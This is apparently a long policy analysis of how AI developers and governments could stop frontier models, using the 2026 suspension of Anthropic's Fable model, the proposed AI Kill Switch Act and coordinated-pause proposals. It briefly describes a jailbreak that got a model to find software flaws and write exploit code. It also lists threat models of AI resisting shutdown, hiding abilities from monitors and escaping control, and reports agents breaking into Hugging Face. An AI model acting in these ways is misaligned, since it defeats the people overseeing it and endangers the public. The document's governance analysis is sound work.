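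*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers both uses novel. Earlier controls had dealt with a model's weights or source code, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or code behind it, was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. At least one customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

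The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic learned that officials were worried about a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Fortune (2026) cited media reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had taken the finding to the White House.

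Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, that it would comply but objected to the decision. It argued that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor, known flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process.

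The company later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Opus 4.8, which it had left running, could also find the same flaws. If the demonstrated ability was dangerous enough to justify the order, leaving Opus 4.8 online made little sense. Officials may instead have feared that the same technique, or a better one, would expose more of the underlying model's hacking skill. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because the government had not published the letter by October.

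Some people suspected another motive. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who could not tell whether the later order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, saying it had described its own product as something like a weapon and should have expected a government to agree.

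### Costs to customers and rivals

Anthropic said its Fable model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those users lost access on a Friday evening but could still use the company's older models. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, told companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to those models. It recommended choosing a replacement for each kind of work and pausing any work that could not tolerate lower quality.

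Customers could also switch to OpenAI. The Next Web reported that its GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text by which developers charge), half the price of Fable. But the government was also restraining OpenAI. According to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), OpenAI launched its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, on 26 June in a preview for only about 20 organisations. It had accepted the delay under protest, and made the models generally available on 9 July.

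Fable did not sell especially well after it returned. A later press report, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion, up 35 percent so far that quarter, after GPT-5.6 was released to the public. The June order explains at most part of this, because GPT-5.6 was considerably cheaper than Fable, businesses were trying to spend less on AI, and Anthropic's own cheaper Opus 5 soon overtook Fable in business spending.

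Investors seem to have faced a temporary shock and a smaller lasting one. A forecaster at FutureSearch modelled Anthropic's value during the ban and after it ended. The central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion, while the pessimistic estimate recovered from about $627 billion during the ban towards $720 billion afterwards. These are one forecaster's figures, but Anthropic also treated the risk as continuing. Its share prospectus warned that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

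### How access returned

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter that let certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product.

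Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. It began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak's rating on the proposed scale depends on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. No agreed scale existed before the order, so the company and the government had no common way to decide whether the Amazon finding was serious enough for a shutdown.

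### What a prepared plan could have changed

Anthropic might have kept more customers online if it had already known who they were. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Checking hundreds of millions of people would be expensive and intrusive. It would be more practical to verify a few hundred organisations that run hospitals, power grids or similar services and can confirm which employees use the model. If the government had accepted those checks beforehand, some of the organisations that waited two weeks for permission might not have lost access.

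Customers could also have prepared by testing a replacement in advance. A hospital that had tested Opus 4.8 on its own referrals would have known by Friday night whether it could rely on the model over the weekend. Without that test, it would have had to choose between an untested replacement and doing the work by hand.

A plan could also have shortened the dispute about evidence. The developer and the government could have agreed in advance who would test a reported jailbreak, how soon they would answer, and what result would allow the model to return. Anthropic would still have needed time to train the classifier, but it might have learned sooner that officials wanted a new one.

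No plan by Anthropic could have created the missing legal process or made the government give its reasons. The company also carried out the order at once, so the case is weak evidence about whether developers can stop their models. It is better evidence about the work that follows a shutdown, including helping customers and deciding when to restart.

### Standing powers and improvised ones

Congress gave the authorities a process for taking over a failing financial group before they needed one. For AI, officials had to improvise in June. An executive order on advanced AI, signed ten days before the letter, had set up voluntary cooperation with developers but gave no one the power to halt a model in use.

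The gap extends beyond the United States. Perez surveyed forty AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when a system could resume. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and they found no stop in about 80 percent. Where someone could have stopped the system but did not, cases of economic or informational harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional element, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

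California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. The bill's definition of a full shutdown included stopping training as well as stopping models already in use.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu also cited Fable and Mythos as reasons for the bill, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

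The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down.

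The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Officials would have to weigh the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure. These clauses make the bill more like bank resolution than its name suggests, because they allow a service to continue after the model has stopped.

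The emergency power begins when the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has happened. That means an AI system has done one of the following outside structured testing:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- behaved in an unintended way that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
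- escaped control, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

The Homeland Security Secretary could order action in proportion to the incident after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to notify users where practicable and preserve the model weights and operating records. Investigators need the exact model to find out what went wrong, and the company needs it to bring the model back. But someone could steal the preserved model, so its storage would need strong security.

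The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order, and up to $2 million for other violations. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so the largest developers could afford even the higher fine for some time. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

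The table compares these powers with the authorities' power over large financial groups and with the June order.

| | Takeover of a large US financial group | Order of 12 June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Treasury Secretary, normally after votes by the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials |
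| Grounds | Ordinary bankruptcy would endanger financial stability | National security, without details | A covered incident has happened |
| What happens to services | Subsidiaries stay open | Two models went offline, while older ones stayed on | Depends on the order; users may move to a backup |
| Legal challenge | If the directors object, a court reviews the takeover within 24 hours | A customer sued | The company can appeal, but must comply first |
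| How it ends | The FDIC restructures or sells the business and settles claims | The government lifted the order after Anthropic added safeguards | The bill sets no conditions for restarting |

As currently worded, the Act would probably not have applied to the June case. Tricking a model into finding software flaws counts as a covered incident only if serious harm follows or the model escapes control. Fable was also only three days old and had earned nothing in the previous year, so it would have been exempt unless officials treated it as part of an older system. The department could change these definitions each year. Prompt corrective action for banks begins before losses reach depositors, whereas the bill's emergency power begins after an incident.

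The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the incident started inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that it stopped being a test once the agents were on the open internet, because the bill's definition of testing requires a controlled environment. But the bill might still not apply, because the company was not offering the model to anyone.

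The bill's supporters include several AI safety groups. One of them, the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers' trust and be able to release products faster. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions on AI could make the United States less competitive. The suspicions about the June order also raise the concern that officials might use an emergency power against a company they dislike. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a report to Congress on each order and allowing the courts to review the order.

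In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will become chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A competing bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Congress has not yet decided how far any federal law should override state rules.

### Practising the switch to another model

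Developers could test now whether they can stop a model and still keep essential services running. A developer could arrange with 200 hospitals and utilities to redirect their requests to an older model for four hours, without telling them the day. If ten of them could not work as usual, the developer would know which ones needed another arrangement. It could then repeat the drill with all its models switched off, since an older version may share the newest one's fault.

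Researchers could also use the June outage to compare businesses that had already approved a replacement for Fable with similar ones that had not, measuring how much work each group lost. If only the prepared businesses lost almost nothing, that would be good evidence that planning helps. If both groups lost about the same, either the replacements were poor or Fable had been too new for anyone to depend on it. Three days is a short time to build a product around a model, so a later withdrawal would be a better test.

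Safety testers should try the same attack on every proposed replacement. Anthropic says the exploit demonstration that worried officials in June worked on all the models it tried, including two from OpenAI and one from China. If a technique like that were dangerous, moving customers to a competitor's model would keep the service running but wouldn't remove the danger. The only safe replacement might then be ordinary software or people.

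The result could change with each generation of models. Suppose an older model can do 95 percent of a hospital's AI work this year but only 60 percent in two years, because the hospital has given its newest model harder jobs. Switching off the newest model would then leave much more work for staff to do by hand, and a hospital that had let those staff go could not replace them quickly.

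## Whether stopping helps competitors

When a bank fails, its rivals often gain. Zhang notes that First Citizens took over all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and loans in March 2023. But nobody at Silicon Valley Bank had to weigh that gain, because the bank did not choose to fail. An AI developer can choose whether to pause, and its managers will want to know what rivals would do in the meantime.

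A serious objection to shutdown plans is that a company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and investors without making the public safer. A rival could build the same dangerous model a few months later with weaker safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a company that withdrew a model early could be overtaken by competitors that cared less about safety. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone.

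Banks that choose to leave the market do not have this problem. A small bank making a solvent exit also hands its customers to competitors, but their deposits are no more dangerous at another bank.

### Two developers and one decision

Two companies can both want a pause and still keep training. Suppose developers A and B both have evidence that their next model could be dangerous, and must each decide whether to stop training for a year. If they make the same choice, each earns $10 billion, because neither takes customers from the other. If only one continues, it earns $16 billion and the other earns $3 billion. Each company that continues adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster, which would cost both companies $40 billion in lost business and legal claims.

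If A continues alone, it can expect $16 billion minus $2 billion (5 percent of $40 billion), or $14 billion. B can expect $3 billion minus the same $2 billion, or $1 billion. If both continue, the chance of disaster is 10 percent, so each can expect $6 billion. The table shows all four outcomes in billions of dollars.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 14 |
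| A continues | A gets 14, B gets 1 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause, worth $10 billion to each, to a race, worth $6 billion to each. But whatever B does, A does better by continuing. If B pauses, A gets $14 billion instead of $10 billion, and if B continues, A gets $6 billion instead of $1 billion. B is in the same position, so in this prisoner's dilemma both continue, and each ends up $4 billion worse off than if both had paused.

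A binding rule can change the result. Continuing is worth $4 billion to A if B pauses and $5 billion if B does not, so a fine of more than $5 billion would make pausing the better choice in both cases. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the maximum fine for ignoring an emergency order is $20 million a day, so a company's fines would take 250 days to reach $5 billion.

A would also do better to pause, even if B continued, if a disaster cost each company more than $140 billion instead of $40 billion. If the cost were between $120 billion and $140 billion, A would pause only if it expected B to pause too. In that range, the companies would need a way to trust each other, but nobody would have to force them to pause.

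These thresholds depend on what managers believe. If they put the added risk at 1 percent instead of 5 percent, a disaster would have to cost their company more than $700 billion before they would pause regardless of what B does. The table also leaves out costs to the public. If a disaster cost the public another $1 trillion, the race would look much worse to a government, but neither company's figures would change.

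Companies also face this choice repeatedly. If A broke a joint pause and B responded by racing in every later year, A would gain $4 billion in the first year and lose $4 billion in each year after that, compared with keeping the pause. A would have good reason to keep its word as long as it cared about the later years. That reasoning fails if B cannot tell that A has resumed training. It also fails if A thinks one year's lead would let it automate its research and stay ahead permanently, because A would then not expect the later losses.

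### What Anthropic promised, and what it changed

Anthropic has been on both sides of this argument. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), committed it to pause if its ability to build larger models outran its ability to make them safe. It would stop scaling up, delay releasing new models, or both. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

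In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also said it would manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, or a long gap between training and release, and that customers would keep their existing models in the meantime. It did not name a sum, but this was closer to a bank's planning than most of what developers have published, because Anthropic recognised that a company has to be able to afford to stop.

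When Anthropic announced the policy, it argued that a company that cannot scale up until it solves a safety problem has a strong incentive to solve it. It also argued that if other developers adopted similar rules, they might compete on safety, which it called a "race to the top".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes it as a substantial change from the original commitment to pause. The policy now separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do itself, which is mainly to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. An appendix contains commitments that depend on competitors. Time magazine reported on the day the policy took effect that Anthropic had promised to match or exceed rivals' safety efforts, and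 to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's main reason was the one in the payoff table, but it also made an argument about safety. If a careful developer stopped and others did not, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In its announcement, the company also said that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without outside help.

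Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy was less binding than many people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise it. Earlier versions had also warned that Anthropic might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A bank, by contrast, cannot rewrite its capital requirements when a competitor takes more risk.

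The new condition, that a company must pause only if it is ahead, makes commercial sense. A company with a six-month lead can pause for three months and still be ahead, while one level with its rivals falls behind on the first day. But the condition also makes the promise least likely to apply when the race is closest, which may be when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

### The argument from being the safest

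A company that cares only about safety could still decide not to stop. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, defended Anthropic's position with an illustrative example, which assumed an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly and only 60 percent if someone else does. Under those assumptions, if Anthropic stops and the others carry on, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

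The conclusion depends on competitors carrying on if Anthropic stops. Suppose instead that stopping might persuade them to join, and that a joint pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. If that chance is 80 percent when Anthropic continues and 60 percent when it stops alone, stopping would be the better choice if Anthropic thought competitors were more than about 57 percent likely to follow, since 57 percent of 95 plus 43 percent of 60 is about 80.

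Any developer can make this argument about itself. If the managers of four companies each believe theirs is the safest, at least three are wrong, but all four will continue. The numbers also compare a world where Anthropic builds the technology with one where somebody else does. In an actual race, Anthropic could continue, make its competitors hurry, and still lose.

### Six weeks in November

Anthropic delayed a training run even though it had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026, in a follow-up to a September essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining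 is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the delay would change much less. Its response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

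The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. Users can add a restriction to a simulated future and see how much later each milestone arrives. Results vary widely with the assumptions, so the group reports medians. Lifland suspects the training delay figure is slightly too low.

A loss of two or three days is about 5 to 7 percent of the six-week delay. The loss is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff and AI agents can keep looking for better training methods on the models they already have, then use whatever they find when the run starts in January.

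Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. This measure has a larger effect in the group's model, though it sounds milder. If Anthropic keeps to it, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

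In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Dewi Gould and J Bostock used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait for each new AI model would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days. The delay can be longer than the wait itself because the wait applies again to each new model, and each model would have helped to build the next. A wait still causes much less delay than a full stop, since researchers continue with a model that is only slightly older.

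The small effect supports one reply to the competitive objection, that a delay may do little harm. If Anthropic's capabilities slip by only three days, its rivals gain almost no advantage in capability, though Anthropic may still lose sales if its next product comes out six weeks late. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, particularly since Amodei announced several other things in the same essay.

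But if stopping barely sets a developer back because the dangerous research continues, the same figure implies that outsiders gain only a few days to prepare. The delay could still be worthwhile for the reasons Amodei gave, because the new model's weights would be harder to steal if better security were in place before training began. A developer writing a shutdown plan would need to decide whether a pause is meant to postpone a capability or to allow time to finish a particular safeguard. A short delay to one training run may be enough to finish the safeguard, but to postpone a capability the developer would have to restrict research as well.

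### Would anyone follow?

A company that stopped completely would send a much stronger signal than one that delayed a training run. If directors closed a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars because they could not make its product safe, politicians would find it hard to dismiss the warning as marketing. Competitors that had justified their own speed by pointing to that company could no longer use that excuse.

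Some people might instead conclude that a company that stopped had been losing the race and wanted a dignified way out. A less scrupulous rival could tell investors that it had solved the problem its competitor could not, then hire the competitor's staff. Even Anthropic's limited delay met with suspicion. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway.

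Smaller signals sometimes influence competitors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. The mechanism also works best for practices that are easy to copy, unlike a long training pause.

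The pauses of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of whether stopping helps competitors. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some of its training, and Anthropic said at the time that its own models would not need a pause. Less than a month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. It gives two reasons for the change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. That accident seems to have persuaded Amodei more than OpenAI's decision to stop did.

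Lifland applies the signalling argument to a country instead of a company, arguing that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, but Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

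### Agreeing to stop together

If a company would lose by stopping alone, developers could agree to stop at the same time. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers or outside auditors would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would then study the capability and add safeguards, and each would resume only after meeting a safety threshold.

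In the earlier virus example, the developer that found its half-trained model giving dangerous help would tell its competitors that day. Any competitor with a similar run under way would stop it too. No competitor would gain an advantage while the first developer worked on its safeguards, so that developer would have less reason to keep quiet.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or all hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. The fourth version is a law that requires both the tests and the pause.

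In the payoff table, public pressure works only if it costs a company that continues at least as much as the fine would have. A bare agreement is too weak with the original numbers, because A still gains $4 billion by breaking it while B keeps it. If a disaster would cost each company $130 billion, an agreement could be enough, since each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. A shared auditor would help build that trust. A law works even without it, provided that the penalties are large enough and somebody can detect a hidden training run.

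Amodei's September plan relies on outside evaluators for that detection. They would have roughly the same access as an employee, and Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators without waiting for others. Without outside evaluators, a company in a joint pause would have little more than its competitors' word that they had stopped.

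The companies would also need to agree where to stop. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only as safeguards improve, according to The Next Web. The measure they suggested came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Developers would commit to not crossing "common limits" until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, according to the idea as quoted in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

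The measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If the companies set a limit of 6, a developer whose training run was approaching that score would have to stop until it could, for example, reliably detect when a model was hiding its intentions.

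Perplexity, like a bank's capital ratio, gives a definite number but leaves things out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not count reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies that reached a perplexity limit would be tempted to do more reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures.

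Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could cheat on a perplexity limit. For example, a developer could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text less well and so score worse, but it might be just as capable. They still think the limit would do some good and could be part of a wider set of rules. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which would also slow the work that continued during Anthropic's delay.

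### Why a joint pause may be illegal

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. A promise between two AI companies not to train better models could closely resemble an agreement to limit output. Alaga and Schuett identified this as a major obstacle in 2023, and Amodei acknowledges in his essay that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

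Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. By that evening, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with its call to slow down, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Six days later, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

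A company is generally free to pause on its own, even if it hopes that others will do the same. Subscribers who sued would therefore have to show that the companies had agreed to pause, and public statements of support may not be enough. But the threat of a lawsuit could still discourage companies from working out the details that make a joint pause reliable, such as the exact day it begins and who may inspect whose computers.

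As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, each developer would adopt the limits individually. That may be legally safer than a contract, but it gives each company less assurance that the others will keep to the limits. A law requiring every developer to stop at a given point would solve both problems, because a company that obeys a law isn't making a private deal with its competitors. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law, ideally with conditions that prevent companies from using them to raise prices.

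### Closing every bank at once

The United States has ordered an entire industry to stop before. By early 1933 depositors no longer knew which banks were sound. Several states had temporarily closed their banks, but this gave people who could not get cash in one state a reason to withdraw it in another. On 6 March, two days after taking office, President Franklin D. Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, in what became known as the bank holiday.

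Four days later, Roosevelt set out how the banks could reopen. Zhang describes how banks in the Federal Reserve system applied to their regional Reserve Bank, which assessed them with help from the national bank examiners. The authorities assessed all of them, not just the worst, so a bank that reopened had passed a check, and depositors had a reason to trust it. The first banks reopened on 13 March.

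A single bank that closed that winter would have confirmed the rumours about it. When all the banks closed together, nobody could infer anything about a particular bank from its closing, and no bank could take another's customers. A joint AI pause would aim for the same effect by having every developer stop on the same day and each resume after passing a common test.

Zhang uses the episode to criticise living wills, which are plans for one firm in trouble and cannot calm a panic that affects the whole system. In Zhang's analogy, putting out one burning house may save the street, but saving one or two houses will not stop a fire that has spread through the whole neighbourhood.

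The bank failures of spring 2023 fit the argument. Silicon Valley Bank had filed a resolution plan with the FDIC the year before, but the plan could not reassure depositors at other banks with losses on similar bonds. The authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including uninsured ones, which cost the insurance fund more than $20 billion. The Federal Reserve also offered one-year loans to any eligible bank with suitable collateral, though most banks never needed them.

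Shutdown plans for AI could fail in the same way if each one relies on other developers staying open. Suppose each of four developers promises that if it has to withdraw its model, its customers, including hospitals, can move to one of the other three. Then researchers discover a jailbreak that works on all four models, and the developers have to withdraw them on the same night. The hospitals now have no other model to switch to. Each plan looks sensible by itself, so somebody would have to read all four together to find this weakness.

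A plan for a single company may be enough when the danger is specific to that company, such as a flaw in its security. If the company stops, competitors gain some business, but the danger does not continue elsewhere. If the danger comes from a training method that every developer uses, one company's pause removes only part of it, and the case for a joint plan is much stronger.

The bank holiday had advantages that an AI pause would lack. The government knew where the banks were, and the public would have noticed if one had opened. A developer could keep training a model in a data centre without any customer knowing. Examiners could judge a bank from its accounts within days, while experts still disagree about how to measure the danger a model poses. Most importantly, Roosevelt did not need the cooperation of banks in other countries. An American AI pause would leave Chinese developers free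 to continue, and the longer it lasted, the more they could narrow the American lead.

### Putting a figure on the cost

Nobody has measured how much ground a developer loses by pausing, although there were several cases to study in 2026. The simplest approach would be to compare the developer with its rivals before and after the pause. Suppose tests showed that a developer was 60 days ahead of its nearest competitor before a six-week pause. A lead of 57 days afterwards would support the AI Futures Project's estimate, while a lead of 20 days would mean the developer had lost nearly as much time as it paused. Anthropic and OpenAI have now published how their perplexity has changed over time, which would help, but researchers would also need measures that account for reinforcement learning.

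A developer should measure the effect on sales separately, for example by recording how many business customers reduced their spending during a pause, how many went to a competitor, and how many had come back six months later. It could track researchers who resigned in the same way. Losing the team that designs the next model might hurt the developer more than losing a customer for a month, which is a modest loss.

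Companies choose when to pause, and they will tend to do so when it disrupts their plans least. A developer that had planned to spend December analysing its last model would lose little by delaying the next one. Evaluators inside the company could check for this by comparing the computing schedule from before the decision with how the chips were used afterwards. If the chips had been due to start pretraining in November and instead stood idle or ran safety tests, the delay was real. If the original schedule already left those weeks free, the pause caused no delay, as Archimedes suspected.

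A forced stop, such as the one the government ordered in June 2026, would be better evidence than a voluntary one, because Anthropic could not have picked a convenient date. Researchers could compare businesses that had used Fable before the order with similar Anthropic customers that had not. If both groups moved to OpenAI at the same rate, lower prices would be a more likely cause than the order.

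The same records should cover what competitors did. If they trained faster while one company was paused, the fear behind Anthropic's 2026 policy would be well founded. If they also slowed down, or carried on as before, stopping alone would do less harm than the companies have assumed.

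## When an AI developer runs out of money

A developer that cannot pay its bills will eventually have to stop operating, regardless of its managers' views on safety or what its rivals do. The bank comparison needs little adjustment here because insolvency is the natural trigger for a shutdown plan, the creditors' losses are in dollars, and a new owner could keep some of the company's services going. The model weights are harder to deal with because a bankruptcy court could treat them as one more asset to sell.

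### The latest accounts

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue from July to September was about twelve times that of a year earlier. But costs grew faster than sales, and a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million became a third-quarter loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed computing power rented on short contracts, which costs much more than power under its multi-year deals.

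Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company records the increase as a loss without paying out any cash.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from investor briefings and leaks. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives its third-quarter operating loss as $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion. That figure is adjusted, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), so it is not strictly comparable with Anthropic's profit of about 15 percent of revenue, which reflects Anthropic's own adjustments.

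| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | About 47 percent | Nearly 50 percent |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion, adjusted |
| Money available | $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line | About $130 billion, according to an unnamed source |
| Future spending | $895.4 billion of commitments | $856 billion projected for computing and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |

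In the last row, Anthropic's figure covers purchases and leases it has already committed to, whereas OpenAI's is a projection from a July presentation. Partners would finance much of the building, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI itself expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in over those five years.

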